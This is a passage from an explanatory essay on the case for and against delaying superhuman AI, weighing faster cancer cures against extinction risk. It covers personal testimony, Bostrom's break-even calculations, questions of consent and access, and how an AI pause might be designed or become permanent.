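Emma Pierson hopes for delays in the creation of superhuman AI, though she has more reason than most people to want a cancer cure quickly. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published by The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that raises the risk of cancer. Her mother, who carries it too, got breast cancer at 45. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries to protect her, which brought on menopause at 35.

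She takes this view partly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, for much the same reasons as Javorsky. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of existing AI. To that extent she rejects the premise of the argument from delay. But she writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. She objects that such AI will change much else besides medicine, and that institutions aren't ready. Her example is the chaotic release of Fable 5, whose first biology safeguards made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models.

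Pierson is giving up the chance of an earlier cure. If, hypothetically, a cure one year sooner would lower her chance of dying by half a percentage point, self-interest alone would justify an added extinction risk of 0.5%, four times the average person's limit. A patient with months to live could rationally accept far more risk, and Pierson's choice doesn't show that such patients are wrong to want faster progress.

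### Who takes the risk and who gets the cures

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy chooses surgery for himself, but nobody has asked the world's 8.2 billion people whether they accept the risks of building advanced AI. Jacob Coxon, who quit his job training models at Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Philbrick, 2026, *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*). *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in Current Affairs, asks why private companies should have such power over humanity's future.

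A supporter of speed can answer that waiting is imposed on people too. A woman dying of cancer never consented to a safety rule that delayed her treatment. No policy will get everyone's consent, so someone answerable to the public should make the decision. Voters can remove a government that sets speed limits, which trade convenience against deaths, but they can't remove the head of an AI company. Leaving the choice to individuals with a lot to gain could also lead to too much risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to accept more.

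Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Some people think a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, which would give more weight to the young and favor waiting. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age are unattractive mostly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

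His argument works only if the cures reach those people in time. If trials and approval take 7.5 years, a patient with two years to live takes on the risk and gets nothing. Poor countries would also face the full extinction risk, but Amodei guesses they might get only half of the health benefits in that decade. If only half of the 10 million people in the starting case got the cure, the break-even risk would drop to 0.06%.

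The invisible graveyard also includes people who die without treatments that already exist, such as the many hepatitis C patients who never get the pills that would cure them. Paying for tests and pills would save many of them without adding any risk of extinction, so anyone persuaded by the argument from delay has at least as much reason to support this spending as to support racing to advanced AI.

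### Whether a pause could ever end

The 0.12% break-even figure assumes that a one-year delay ends after one year. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding it should. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each year, the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same preference may have replaced them.

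Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters. Never getting a cure for cancer would lose people about as much life as a 7% risk of extinction. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, that chance would add a loss equivalent to about a 0.35% risk of extinction, roughly three times the loss from the year itself. If a permanent ban also meant giving up Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, the added loss would be equivalent to a risk of almost 5%. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because medicine would keep improving without more advanced AI. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single company or international body controlled the technology.

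A pause can fail in other ways. Companies might move their work to less careful countries, or armies might continue it in secret. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to try again when the danger was greater.

The design of a pause therefore matters as much as its length. If a leading company stops on its own, the pause ends when a rival catches up, and Bostrom notes that current leads last only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause. Two governments could also agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle. Bostrom thinks a rule that allowed development once it met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, though the standards would be hard to write. A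 legislature could instead set an end date and require a new vote to extend the pause. That would make a permanent ban less likely, but the pause might run out before anyone knew how to make the AI safe.
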